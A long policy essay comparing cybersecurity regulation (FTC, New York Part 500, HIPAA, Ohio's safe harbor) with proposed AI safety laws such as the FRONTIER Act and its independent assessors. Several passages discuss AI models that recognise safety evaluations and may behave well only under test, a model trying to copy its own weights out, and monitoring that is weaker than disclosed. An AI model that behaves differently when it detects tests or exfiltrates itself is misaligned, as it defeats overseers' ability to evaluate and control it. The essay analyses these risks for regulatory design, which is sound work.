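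The FTC exempted companies with data on fewer than 5,000 consumers from some duties, including the scheduled tests and the report to the board. These companies must still use encryption and multi-factor authentication. Car dealers had asked for a limit of 100,000. The FTC counted consumers instead of revenue or employees because even a tiny company can hold a lot of sensitive data. A company just over the limit can qualify by deleting old records, which makes a breach less harmful.

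### New York's Part 500 and the HIPAA rewrite

The FTC modeled its amendments on Part 500, New York's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. The state's Department of Financial Services has enforced Part 500 since 2017. The regulation also requires companies to certify each year that they have complied. In 2021 the brokerage National Securities Corporation paid $3 million, partly because it had certified compliance without fully installing multi-factor authentication. It is much easier to prove that such a certification is false than to prove that a company lied about having "reasonable" security.

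Another settlement that year showed the limits of listing required controls. Residential Mortgage Services, a lender, had multi-factor authentication on its email, but an employee repeatedly approved an intruder's login requests. The lender did not report the intrusion within the 72 hours Part 500 allowed, and the department learned of it through an examination the following year. The lender paid $1.5 million to settle.

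The federal security regulation for health data, issued under HIPAA, divides its detailed instructions into "required" and "addressable" items. Encryption is addressable, so a hospital must decide whether it is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If not, the hospital must record its reasons and use an equivalent measure where that would be reasonable. In *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), HHS said that organizations were treating addressable items as optional, and proposed to abolish the distinction.

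HHS's proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule would require encryption and multi-factor authentication with few exceptions. The agency's fact sheet, *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, also lists vulnerability scans every six months, simulated attacks every year and written procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours. HHS accepted that these requirements would leave hospitals less flexibility. The proposal would also make clear that safeguards must protect all patient data, a point on which HHS had lost to M.D. Anderson in court.

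The rewrite of the HIPAA Security Rule is still unfinished. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, reported that the government had delayed the target date from May 2026 to July 2027 and now classed the project as a "long-term action".

Even the stricter text would leave some questions open. The EHR Association, a trade group for makers of medical records software, objected in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that encryption would have to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" but HHS had not named any. The FTC's amendments contain a similar phrase. Both agencies wanted a definition that would last, so they put a small open-ended standard inside a rule.

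### Do detailed rules prevent breaches?

Nobody seems to have measured whether Part 500 or the FTC's amendments reduced breaches, but there is better evidence about individual safeguards. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer et al., 2023), a Microsoft study, estimated that multifactor authentication cut the risk of account takeover by about 99 percent. But a company that installs a safeguard only because the law requires it may benefit less.

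Two studies of American health care suggest that this happens. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found no drop in publicized data losses at hospitals that used encryption, and an increase in losses from missing equipment and internal fraud. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, found that investing in security before a breach reduced failures, but less so when the investment came from outside pressure. Neither study is conclusive, because hospitals that adopt a safeguard may differ from the rest in other ways.

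These findings fit a common objection to detailed rules, that companies will complete the checklist and stop thinking about their own risks. An overarching general duty can help prevent this. The Safeguards Rule kept one, and it still requires companies to base their programs on a risk assessment. HHS relies heavily on a similar duty. In all four ransomware settlements described in Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026), the agency alleged that the organization had not carried out an accurate and thorough risk analysis. "Thorough" is open-ended, but a company that has done no analysis cannot use that vagueness as a defense.

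### Computing thresholds

The most important rules in AI law determine whom the law covers. California's SB 53 applies to developers that use at least 10^26 operations to train a model, and it imposes stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25, though Kodama and Chen note that the European AI Office can grant waivers.

These thresholds are easy to apply because a developer knows how many chips it is using and for how long. Suppose it trains a model on 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together the chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second, so the model would pass the EU threshold after about two weeks and California's after almost five months. The developer can work out which laws will apply before training starts.

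But the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to danger. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let the model spend longer on each question, and get much better results without coming near the threshold. A specialized model for designing viruses might need far less computing than a chatbot, and SB 53 would not cover it anyway because the law applies only to general-purpose models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended using thresholds to pick out models for closer examination, but not to decide which safeguards they need. If a threshold then picks out a harmless model by mistake, its developer has to do some paperwork but can still release it.

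Thresholds also become less accurate as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in a little over two years with 10^25, well below California's threshold.

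The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make outdated thresholds hard to fix. Officials would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but they could only raise the thresholds. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a computing threshold, which would take another act of Congress. The restriction protects small developers from officials who want to expand the law's reach. The largest developers would probably stay covered as long as their training runs kept growing, but the bill would miss developers that caught up using less computing power.

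### Reporting deadlines

| Text | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

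A missed reporting deadline is simple to prove once an enforcer knows when the developer discovered and reported the incident. Which incidents a rule covers matters more than how many days it allows for reporting. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the House bill would give the developer 72 hours to report the theft, and the EU's Code would give it five days. SB 53 would not require a report, because it treats unauthorized access to weights as a reportable incident only if the access leads to death or injury.

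A deadline also doesn't help with incidents that a developer never notices. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so poor monitoring can delay the duty to report indefinitely. New York caught the mortgage lender because it sent examiners, and an AI regulator would need a similar way to find unreported incidents.

Some evidence suggests that reporting rules reduce harm. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that state laws requiring companies to tell people about breaches cut the resulting identity theft by about 6 percent. The effect may not carry over to AI, because the House bill's incident reports would be confidential, so they could not warn the public directly.

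### Rewriting a rule takes years

HHS proposed one set of HIPAA changes in July 2010 and finished it in January 2013, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). The FTC began a review in 2016, proposed amendments in 2019, and published the final version two years and eight months later. According to Alder (2026), in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, HHS took five years, 11 months and six days to complete a change to the health privacy rules in November 2026.

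AI moves much faster than that. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, and frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for the company's models. If a law had required special safeguards for any model scoring above 75 percent, Astra would have needed them only under the adapted setup. Lawmakers would have had to specify which setup counted, and within a year or two the test might no longer have distinguished between leading models.

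Costs change just as quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that continued for two and a half years, about as long as the quicker rewrites above, a task that cost $1 million when officials proposed a rule would cost less than $2,000 by the time they finished it. A rule is therefore risky if it assumes that only rich organizations can afford a dangerous use. The estimate covers the cost of running models, so it does not show how fast a training threshold goes out of date.

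In the invented example based on Kaplow's model, rewriting a rule every nine months cost about as much as using an open-ended standard. Regulators have rarely rewritten rules anywhere near that often. The House bill would require officials to review their minimum requirements for developers' frameworks every year, but the officials would still have to propose changes and consider public comments, as HHS does.

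Security rules go out of date more slowly. The default passwords and unencrypted card numbers in the FTC's 2005 case against BJ's would still be serious failures today. An outdated security rule usually requires too little, as HIPAA's encryption provisions did once encryption was cheap and built into most software. A general duty can cover the gap until officials update the rule. An outdated safety test is more dangerous because a developer can pass it and present the result as proof that its model is safe, especially if the model detects that it is being tested.

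### What AI rules could require now

Lawmakers can already set fixed rules for reporting, and such rules suit record-keeping at least as well. The House bill would require developers to keep each full compliance audit for as long as they offer a model, plus five years. A broader rule could make them keep the date, settings and results of every safety test, including tests the model failed. Such a rule would cost little and would still make sense after testing methods changed. The records would also give an enforcer evidence in a later case over whether the developer took reasonable care.

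Rules on the security of model weights could be more detailed than those in most current texts. SB 53 and the House bill require large developers to describe how they protect weights, but neither specifies any safeguards. The EU's Code requires protection against outside criminals and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. Its appendix lists some safeguards, such as encrypting stored weights, and lets developers substitute others that achieve the same objectives. A legislature could require the least controversial of these safeguards, much as the FTC did, and add access logs and a yearly simulated attack.

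That list would be a minimum, and developers would still need a general duty to protect model weights against attackers who can get past the listed safeguards. In 2021 the FTC declined to require encryption of data while a computer is using it, because too few companies had adopted the technology. Weights are in use whenever a model answers questions, so a rule that covered only stored files would leave them exposed for much of the time.

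Fixed rules are poorly suited to deciding whether a developer's tests were thorough enough, how often its safeguards may fail or how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. A rule can require tests before release and give outside evaluators 20 business days to run them, but a regulator cannot use it to judge whether the evaluators asked the right questions.

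## Can the law require a result instead of a method?

A law can require a safe result and let the developer choose how to reach it. This avoids writing safeguards into law that will soon be outdated, but someone must be able to measure the result. Nobody can yet measure the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe precisely enough to enforce such a law. The most developed bill in Congress, the House's FRONTIER Act, therefore relies on outside assessors to judge each developer's plans and precautions.

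Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has written much of the research on this choice. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), he and the political scientist David Lazer divided a company's work into planning, acting and producing an output. A rule that requires encryption controls how the company acts, and an outcome standard controls its output. Management-based regulation controls its planning by requiring it to study its own risks and write a plan to control them. Usually the company must also follow the plan and keep records.

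Outcome standards work well when the result is easy to test. American regulations on medicine bottles, for example, require that at least 80 percent of a panel of small children fail to open the package within ten minutes, even after a demonstration. The regulations don't prescribe a type of cap, and manufacturers have met the requirement with many different designs.

Coglianese and Lazer recommended management-based regulation where companies differ a lot and their output is hard to test. Meat processing meets both conditions. Inspectors cannot test every sausage for salmonella, and a slaughterhouse has different hazards from a cannery. Each American plant must therefore work out where contamination could enter, set limits such as a cooking temperature, and record whether it keeps to them.

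Requiring companies to plan can work, at least for a while. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied state laws that made factories plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. Releases fell about 30 percent further at factories under these laws than at others, but the effect disappeared after about six years. Some of the laws, including the one in Massachusetts, didn't require factories to carry out their plans. Planning may have helped mostly by revealing cheap improvements, which eventually ran out.

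Coglianese and Colton Crum argued in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025) that management-based regulation suits AI because the systems and their uses vary so much. But an inspector who cannot measure the risk directly must still be able to tell a good plan for managing it from a bad one.

### Leaky buildings and Volkswagen

New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with outcome standards in the early 1990s. Walls had to provide "adequate resistance" to moisture from outside, and most structural parts had to last at least 50 years. Builders put up thousands of houses with plaster-like cladding, narrow eaves and, later in the decade, untreated timber frames. Water got behind the cladding, could not drain away and rotted the frames. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

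An inspector could not measure whether a new house would stay dry for 50 years, so someone had to judge the design. This was often a private certifier, whom the builder could hire instead of using the local council. Peter May (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, put much of the blame on weak accountability. The new system gave builders more freedom without making anyone clearly answerable for the results. Once claims mounted, insurers stopped covering certifiers for leaks, and many homeowners had to pursue the councils.

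Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet a much more exact standard, a limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. The company's software used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to recognize the official laboratory test. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring the cars' emissions on the road with portable instruments.

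The two failures call for different remedies. New Zealand needed better judges of compliance and earlier warning signs, because the result took years to appear. American regulators could measure emissions, but they had to do it where the car could not detect the test. An AI regulator would face both problems, since catastrophes are rare and models can often detect tests.

### What the FRONTIER Act counts as acceptable

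The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill (H.R. 9925) defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. The FTC's unfairness test involves a similar comparison, so the definition should be easier to defend against a vagueness challenge than the word "acceptable" alone.

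Suppose a model would bring $40 billion in benefits and might cause a single catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion if the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and $100 billion if it is 1 in 100, so the model passes in the first case and fails in the second. The expected loss equals the benefits when the chance is 1 in 250.

The benefits also depend on what the assessor compares the model with. If a competitor already sells a model that is nearly as good, this one might add only $4 billion in benefits. The dividing line would then be 1 in 2,500, and the model would fail even at 1 in 1,000. The bill doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those it adds to what existing models provide.

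The definition could also excuse a developer that skips a cheap precaution. For example, a $10 million filter might cut the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, preventing $5 billion in expected losses. Leaving it out would be negligent under the Hand formula. But the model would pass the bill's test without the filter, because its $40 billion in benefits already exceed the $10 billion expected loss. The test therefore lets developers of more useful models leave more avoidable risk in place.

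### Can an assessor tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000?

With no past catastrophes to count, an assessor would probably estimate these odds by breaking the disaster into steps. It might put the chance that a capable group tries to start a pandemic with the model's help at 1 in 5, the chance that the group gets past the safeguards at 1 in 10, and the chance that the model's help makes the attack succeed at 1 in 20. The product is 1 in 1,000. If each step is twice as likely, the product is 1 in 125 and the model fails. Few experts would claim to know any of the three numbers to within a factor of two.

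Testing is most useful for the safeguards. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get past a filter and none succeeds, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed. Software can make thousands of attempts cheaply. But the result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried, and it doesn't measure how many terrorists will try or whether the model's help would matter.

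The best recent evidence on what outsiders can judge is the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against the company's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

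METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports giving assessors access to confidential material. It also suggests that the bill's test would be hard to apply, because METR was judging only whether the risk was "low", and deciding whether the risk is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 would be considerably harder.

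An assessor can sometimes avoid estimating small probabilities by showing that a model cannot do something dangerous. For example, if the model cannot guide a trained biologist through the difficult steps of making a pathogen, its filter's failure rate matters less. METR relied largely on this kind of argument, which gets weaker as models improve.

Testing becomes less informative if the model knows about it, because the model might behave well only because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example by giving it a chance to deceive someone. Tests of child-resistant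 medicine bottles don't have this problem, since a small child has no reason to pretend that a bottle is hard to open.

The comparison with Volkswagen is imperfect, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat, while a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. The 96 percent figure also doesn't show that the model behaved differently when it was suspicious. If it is just as suspicious in ordinary use, it may behave just as well there. But an assessor who saw only the test results could not tell whether it does, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

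Measuring the cars on the road solved the problem with Volkswagen, and an assessor could similarly examine records of what a model does for real users and inside the company. The House bill would allow this, since it gives assessors access to "records, personnel, systems" and covers a developer's internal use of its models. Such records would show frequent misbehavior fairly well, but they would be much less useful for estimating the chance of misbehavior that might occur once in a million conversations.

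### Licensing and assessment

The bill would have independent verification organizations (IVOs) judge catastrophic risk. These would be private assessors licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would update them and follow up on problems, and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry, and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure that catastrophic risk from the models it assessed was at acceptable levels. Almost no applicant could meet that last requirement if it were read literally, because an assessor cannot make a developer fix the problems it finds.

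Only "very large" developers would need an IVO, meaning companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion on research before it had any revenue and still avoid assessment. He would require assessment for companies that meet either condition.

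The IVO would report to the developer and the under secretary at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about any recommended fixes, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether that was enough. The developer would also have to publish the report, with sensitive details removed, within 30 days of receiving it. If new information overturned a favorable finding, the IVO would have to report that within seven days.

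Even if everything went smoothly, the first report might arrive about two years after the bill became law. The under secretary would have 180 days to write licensing regulations, and developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first suitable one got its license. If the under secretary never licensed a suitable IVO, the duty to hire one would never take effect.

That is a real possibility, because the bill does little to set up the office that would issue the licenses. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill authorizes no funding for the office, gives it no special power to hire and lets it charge very few fees. The fees in the July text cover only the cost of registering developers. According to King, an earlier draft by the same sponsors would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards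 and Innovation, an existing government group that tests AI models, and made it part of the licensing system.

An assessor also depends on people inside the company to learn about problems that the company's records don't show. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The bill would let members of the public, presumably including employees, confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an engineer who saw colleagues hiding test results from an IVO might have no incident to report, and the bill would not protect the engineer from being fired.

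### What happens when a model fails?

The July text contains no penalty for missing the acceptable level. It does penalize developers that break the bill's transparency and reporting duties, fail to register, fail to cooperate with the assessment or disobey an emergency order.

| Event | Consequence under the July text |
|---|---|
| A very large developer hires no IVO, denies it access or fails to file a required response | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
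| The IVO finds the precautions inadequate, but sees no imminent catastrophic risk | No fine; the developer must respond in writing |
| The IVO finds them inadequate and sees an imminent catastrophic risk | The IVO must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours |
| A developer violates an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison for willful violations |
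| An IVO approves models that turn out to fall short | Loss of license, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix |

Suppose an IVO reports twice a year that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. Each time, the developer could truthfully reply within 14 days that it intends to change nothing, and it would owe no penalty under this part of the bill. It would still have to publish the criticism, which might worry customers and investors. Someone injured later could use the report as evidence of negligence, since the bill doesn't protect developers from lawsuits.

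The bill does protect the assessors. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury that resulted from the IVO's willful misconduct. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, and would lose if the IVO had followed its legal obligations and the under secretary's guidance. This protection makes some sense, because few organizations would assess such models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it leaves a careless IVO with little to lose except its license. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly misrepresenting its findings, but sets no fine for doing so.

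The penalty clause also seems to contain a drafting error. It covers violations of a subsection on state attorneys general, which places no duties on developers, but omits the next subsection, which requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment records for five years. A developer that threw away those records could face a court order to comply but no fine under the penalty clause. Germer (2026) argued in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

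Emergency orders have the strongest penalties, and the bill avoids the vagueness that made the FTC's order against LabMD unenforceable. Each order must describe the conduct that creates the risk, the restrictions, the deadline for compliance and the conditions for lifting it. If the developer could fix the problem, the order must explain how. The order also normally applies to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by making a slightly different copy.

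The trigger for these orders is much less clear. The bill defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a large enough disaster. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion is arguably material, and it is present as soon as the model exists. On that reading, the secretary could block a model that an IVO had just approved, because the emergency power doesn't require weighing the risk against the model's benefits. A court would more likely give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, that the disaster is close. The secretary could then do nothing about a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe at some point in the next ten years.

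### Would competition make assessors better or more lenient?

Supporters hope that IVOs will compete on quality. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the objective, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to reach it. King thinks such a market would attract former AI engineers and insurance experts, and that each IVO would protect its reputation and license. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for similar reasons and described it as a way to earn public trust.

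This approach has advantages over a detailed federal rulebook. An IVO could change its tests in weeks, and several IVOs using different methods might find a problem that a single agency would miss. Private firms can also pay more than the government, which has struggled to hire people who understand frontier models.

Critics worry that developers will shop for a lenient assessor, because under the July text each developer would choose and pay its own IVO. King writes that no developer wants an IVO that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but a developer with a product to release may also prefer an IVO that asks fewer questions. Only a handful of companies would be large enough to need an IVO, so an IVO that lost a single client could lose much of its income.

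An assessor's track record would do little to expose leniency. If an IVO approves ten models, each with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, there is about a 90 percent chance that none of them will. The IVO would then look as reliable as one that approved only much safer models. New Zealand's certifiers also looked reliable until the walls began to rot. The under secretary could revoke an IVO's license for approving models that fell short, but would first have to discover the failure.

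The July text relies heavily on future regulations to prevent this. For the simpler audits of whether a developer has followed its own framework, the bill bans financial ties and payments that depend on the result. It has no such ban for IVOs, but requires the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest. It also requires a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on whether IVOs are independent of the industry.

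There is good evidence that changing who picks and pays the assessor can make assessments more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to about half of 473 factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

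The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The repeated measurements may have been essential, and they were possible because a second auditor could return to the same chimney. A second IVO could rerun a test of an AI model, but it could not check an estimate that the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000.

### The November revisions and Anthropic's bill

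Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section*, 2026). The update would assign evaluators to developers, which answers the main objection to the July text. It would also let the government issue corrective orders requiring a developer to fix a problem.

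Corrective orders could let a regulator act after a critical report but before an emergency, as long as they don't also require an imminent risk. They would turn a vague duty into specific instructions for one company. An official would still have to decide that the existing safeguards were inadequate, and the developer could bring its own experts to argue otherwise.

If the government chooses each company's evaluator, an administration could send a friendly evaluator to a company it likes and a hostile one to a company it doesn't. Random assignment from a list of licensed evaluators would reduce this risk. Evaluators would still have to compete on quality to get onto the list, but could no longer win clients by being lenient.

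Anthropic has promoted a weaker system. In October, Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would not require evaluators to have a license, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough".

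Without licenses, evaluators could start work sooner, and the system would not depend on an unfunded office. But the government would lose its simplest way to remove a bad evaluator. Requiring a court's approval would protect developers from a careless or political decision, a reasonable concern when a single official could stop a company's main product. It would also force the government to prove its case before it could act. Under the House bill, the commerce secretary could act first, and a judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

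The difference matters most for a model like the one with a 1 in 100 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. Its expected harm is two and a half times its benefits, so it fails the House bill's definition of acceptable. Under Anthropic's bill, officials would have to persuade a judge that the disaster was imminent, even though it had only a 1 percent chance of happening.

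## Do safe harbors clarify a vague duty or weaken it?

A safe harbor protects a company that follows a named practice from some or all liability. Ohio and a few other states offer one to businesses that follow recognized cybersecurity guidance, and lawmakers have tried to create similar ones for AI developers. A safe harbor makes a vague duty clearer if a company can easily tell whether it qualifies. But conditions that are easy to check are often easy to meet, and a company that has met them has less reason to do more.

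### Five kinds of protection

Suppose hackers steal data from a careless company, and its customers lose $10 million. A jury would add $5 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, and a regulator would fine the company $2 million. The table lists five kinds of safe harbor, from strongest to weakest. Only the weakest kind affects the fine in this example.

| Protection | Who has to prove what | What a qualifying company owes |
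|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The company proves that it meets any conditions; its carelessness doesn't matter | Nothing to customers |
| Affirmative defense | The company proves that it followed the named practice | Nothing to customers |
| Rebuttable presumption | The company proves that it followed the practice; customers must then prove that it was careless anyway | $15 million if the customers succeed |
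| Bar on punitive damages | Customers prove carelessness; the company proves that it followed the practice | $10 million |
| Reduced penalty | The company persuades the regulator that it followed the practice | $15 million to customers and a smaller fine |

An affirmative defense defeats a claim even if everything the injured person alleges is true. Its strength depends on how hard it is to qualify for it. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI bill, called a defense that required only a private certificate "near total immunity".

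A rebuttable presumption of care helps a company most when the company would otherwise have to prove it was careful, as in European suits over stolen data. In an American negligence case, the injured person already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption may add very little.

### A claim under Ohio's law

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, created an affirmative defense for companies with good security programs. Suppose a Cleveland retailer with 80 employees leaves one server without an urgent security update for three months. Hackers use the unpatched flaw to steal the Social Security numbers of 40,000 customers, who sue in an Ohio court.

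The retailer would first check what kind of claim it faces. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the defense covers only tort claims alleging that a lack of reasonable security led to a breach. It would apply if the customers sued for negligence, but probably not if they sued over a broken promise in the retailer's privacy policy.

The retailer must then show that it had a written security program and complied with it. If the program required staff to install urgent updates within 30 days, the customers would argue that the retailer broke its own policy.

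The program must also follow a recognized framework. The retailer can choose one or combine several from a main list that includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cybersecurity framework, the CIS controls that California's attorney general endorsed in 2016, and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. Hospitals and banks can use the federal security requirements that already apply to them. A company can also use the payment card industry's standard, but only together with a framework from the main list. ZwillGen questioned why anyone would do that, since the other framework is enough by itself.

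The program only has to "reasonably conform" to the framework, not match it exactly. The statute's section headed "Reasonable conformance" is circular, because it explains only that a program qualifies if it "reasonably conforms" to the current version of a listed framework.

The program's size must also fit the company, which Ohio judges by five factors: the company's size and complexity, its activities, its resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost and availability of security tools. An 80-person retailer could therefore do less than a national bank. But if it stores Social Security numbers, two of the factors would count against skipping an update, because the data is sensitive and updates are usually cheap to install. The statute doesn't rank the factors, and SB 1047's list had the same problem.

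Finally, the retailer must have conformed to any final revision of its framework within one year of the revision's publication. NIST published a major revision of its framework in February 2024, so a retailer using that framework could rely on the old version for a breach in January 2025 but not for one in March.

At trial, the retailer's expert would testify that one missed update is a minor lapse in a sound program. The customers' expert would reply that a program that leaves a server exposed for three months doesn't reasonably conform to any of these frameworks. They would have had much the same argument about "reasonable care". KMK Law, an Ohio firm, noted that scaling adds more questions of judgment and that the company bears the initial burden of proof. ZwillGen pointed out that NIST's frameworks have no standard certification process, so the retailer can't easily settle the matter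 with a certificate.

The defense may still save a company that made one careless mistake. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury could find the retailer liable for the missed update alone. Under Ohio's law, the retailer can defend itself by pointing to its program as a whole. But the companies that qualify most easily would seldom lose a negligence case anyway.

### How other security laws compare

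Utah created a similar defense in 2021. It covers more kinds of claims than Ohio's, and a company can qualify by following its own reasonable security program instead of a listed framework. But the company loses the defense if it knew about a threat, failed to act on it within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. If the Cleveland retailer were in Utah and its staff had ignored warnings about the server, it would lose the defense even if the rest of its program was good.

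Connecticut's 2021 law bars only punitive damages. To qualify, companies must follow a recognized framework and adopt revisions within six months, half the time Ohio allows. The law makes an exception for gross negligence and willful or wanton conduct. Connecticut courts generally award punitive damages only for reckless or malicious behavior, so the exception removes most of the cases in which the protection would matter. Even without the exception, a company would save little, because punitive damages in the state's ordinary tort cases usually cover only the winner's legal costs.

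Texas SB 2610, which took effect in September 2025, also bars punitive damages but has no such exception. It applies only to businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and its conditions depend on size:

- Businesses with fewer than 20 employees need simple measures, including password policies and staff training.
- Those with 20 to 99 employees need moderate ones, including the most basic group of CIS controls.
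- Larger ones need a program based on a full framework.

The owner of a ten-person shop can check in an afternoon whether the shop has a password policy and has trained its staff, so Texas gives small businesses more certainty than Ohio does. They must still pay their customers' losses.

Congress chose the weakest form of safe harbor for health data. Under a January 2021 amendment to the HITECH Act, HHS must consider whether an organization had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. If so, HHS may reduce a fine, end an audit early or ask for less in a settlement. HHS can't use the lack of these practices as a reason to increase a fine. The amendment doesn't specify how much credit an organization should get, so a hospital deciding whether to spend $2 million on a new program can't tell how much it would save.

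### Have these laws changed anything?

There is very little evidence that courts have used these laws. *Safe harbor requirements* (2026), a page from the legal database Counsel Stack, lists two 2025 decisions as related to Ohio's defense, but that doesn't mean either court accepted it. After eight years, no well-known case seems to have been decided on the phrase "reasonably conforms". Most data breach lawsuits settle or end on other grounds, so the defense may have lowered some settlements without any public record of it.

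There also seems to be no good study of whether companies in these states improved their security. The effect is probably small, because a company with customers in 30 states gets limited benefit from a defense in one of them. It may already have adopted a framework because an insurer or a large customer demanded it.

Medicine offers better evidence. Maine let doctors use official treatment guidelines as a defense to malpractice claims for most of the 1990s, but they hardly ever did. Kachalia and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety*, reviewed 266 past malpractice claims in Oregon and estimated that a similar safe harbor would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favor in about 1 percent of them. They thought the larger benefit might come from persuading doctors to follow good guidelines, but doctors have less reason to change their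 practice if they learn that the defense almost never matters.

### Colorado and Texas apply the idea to AI

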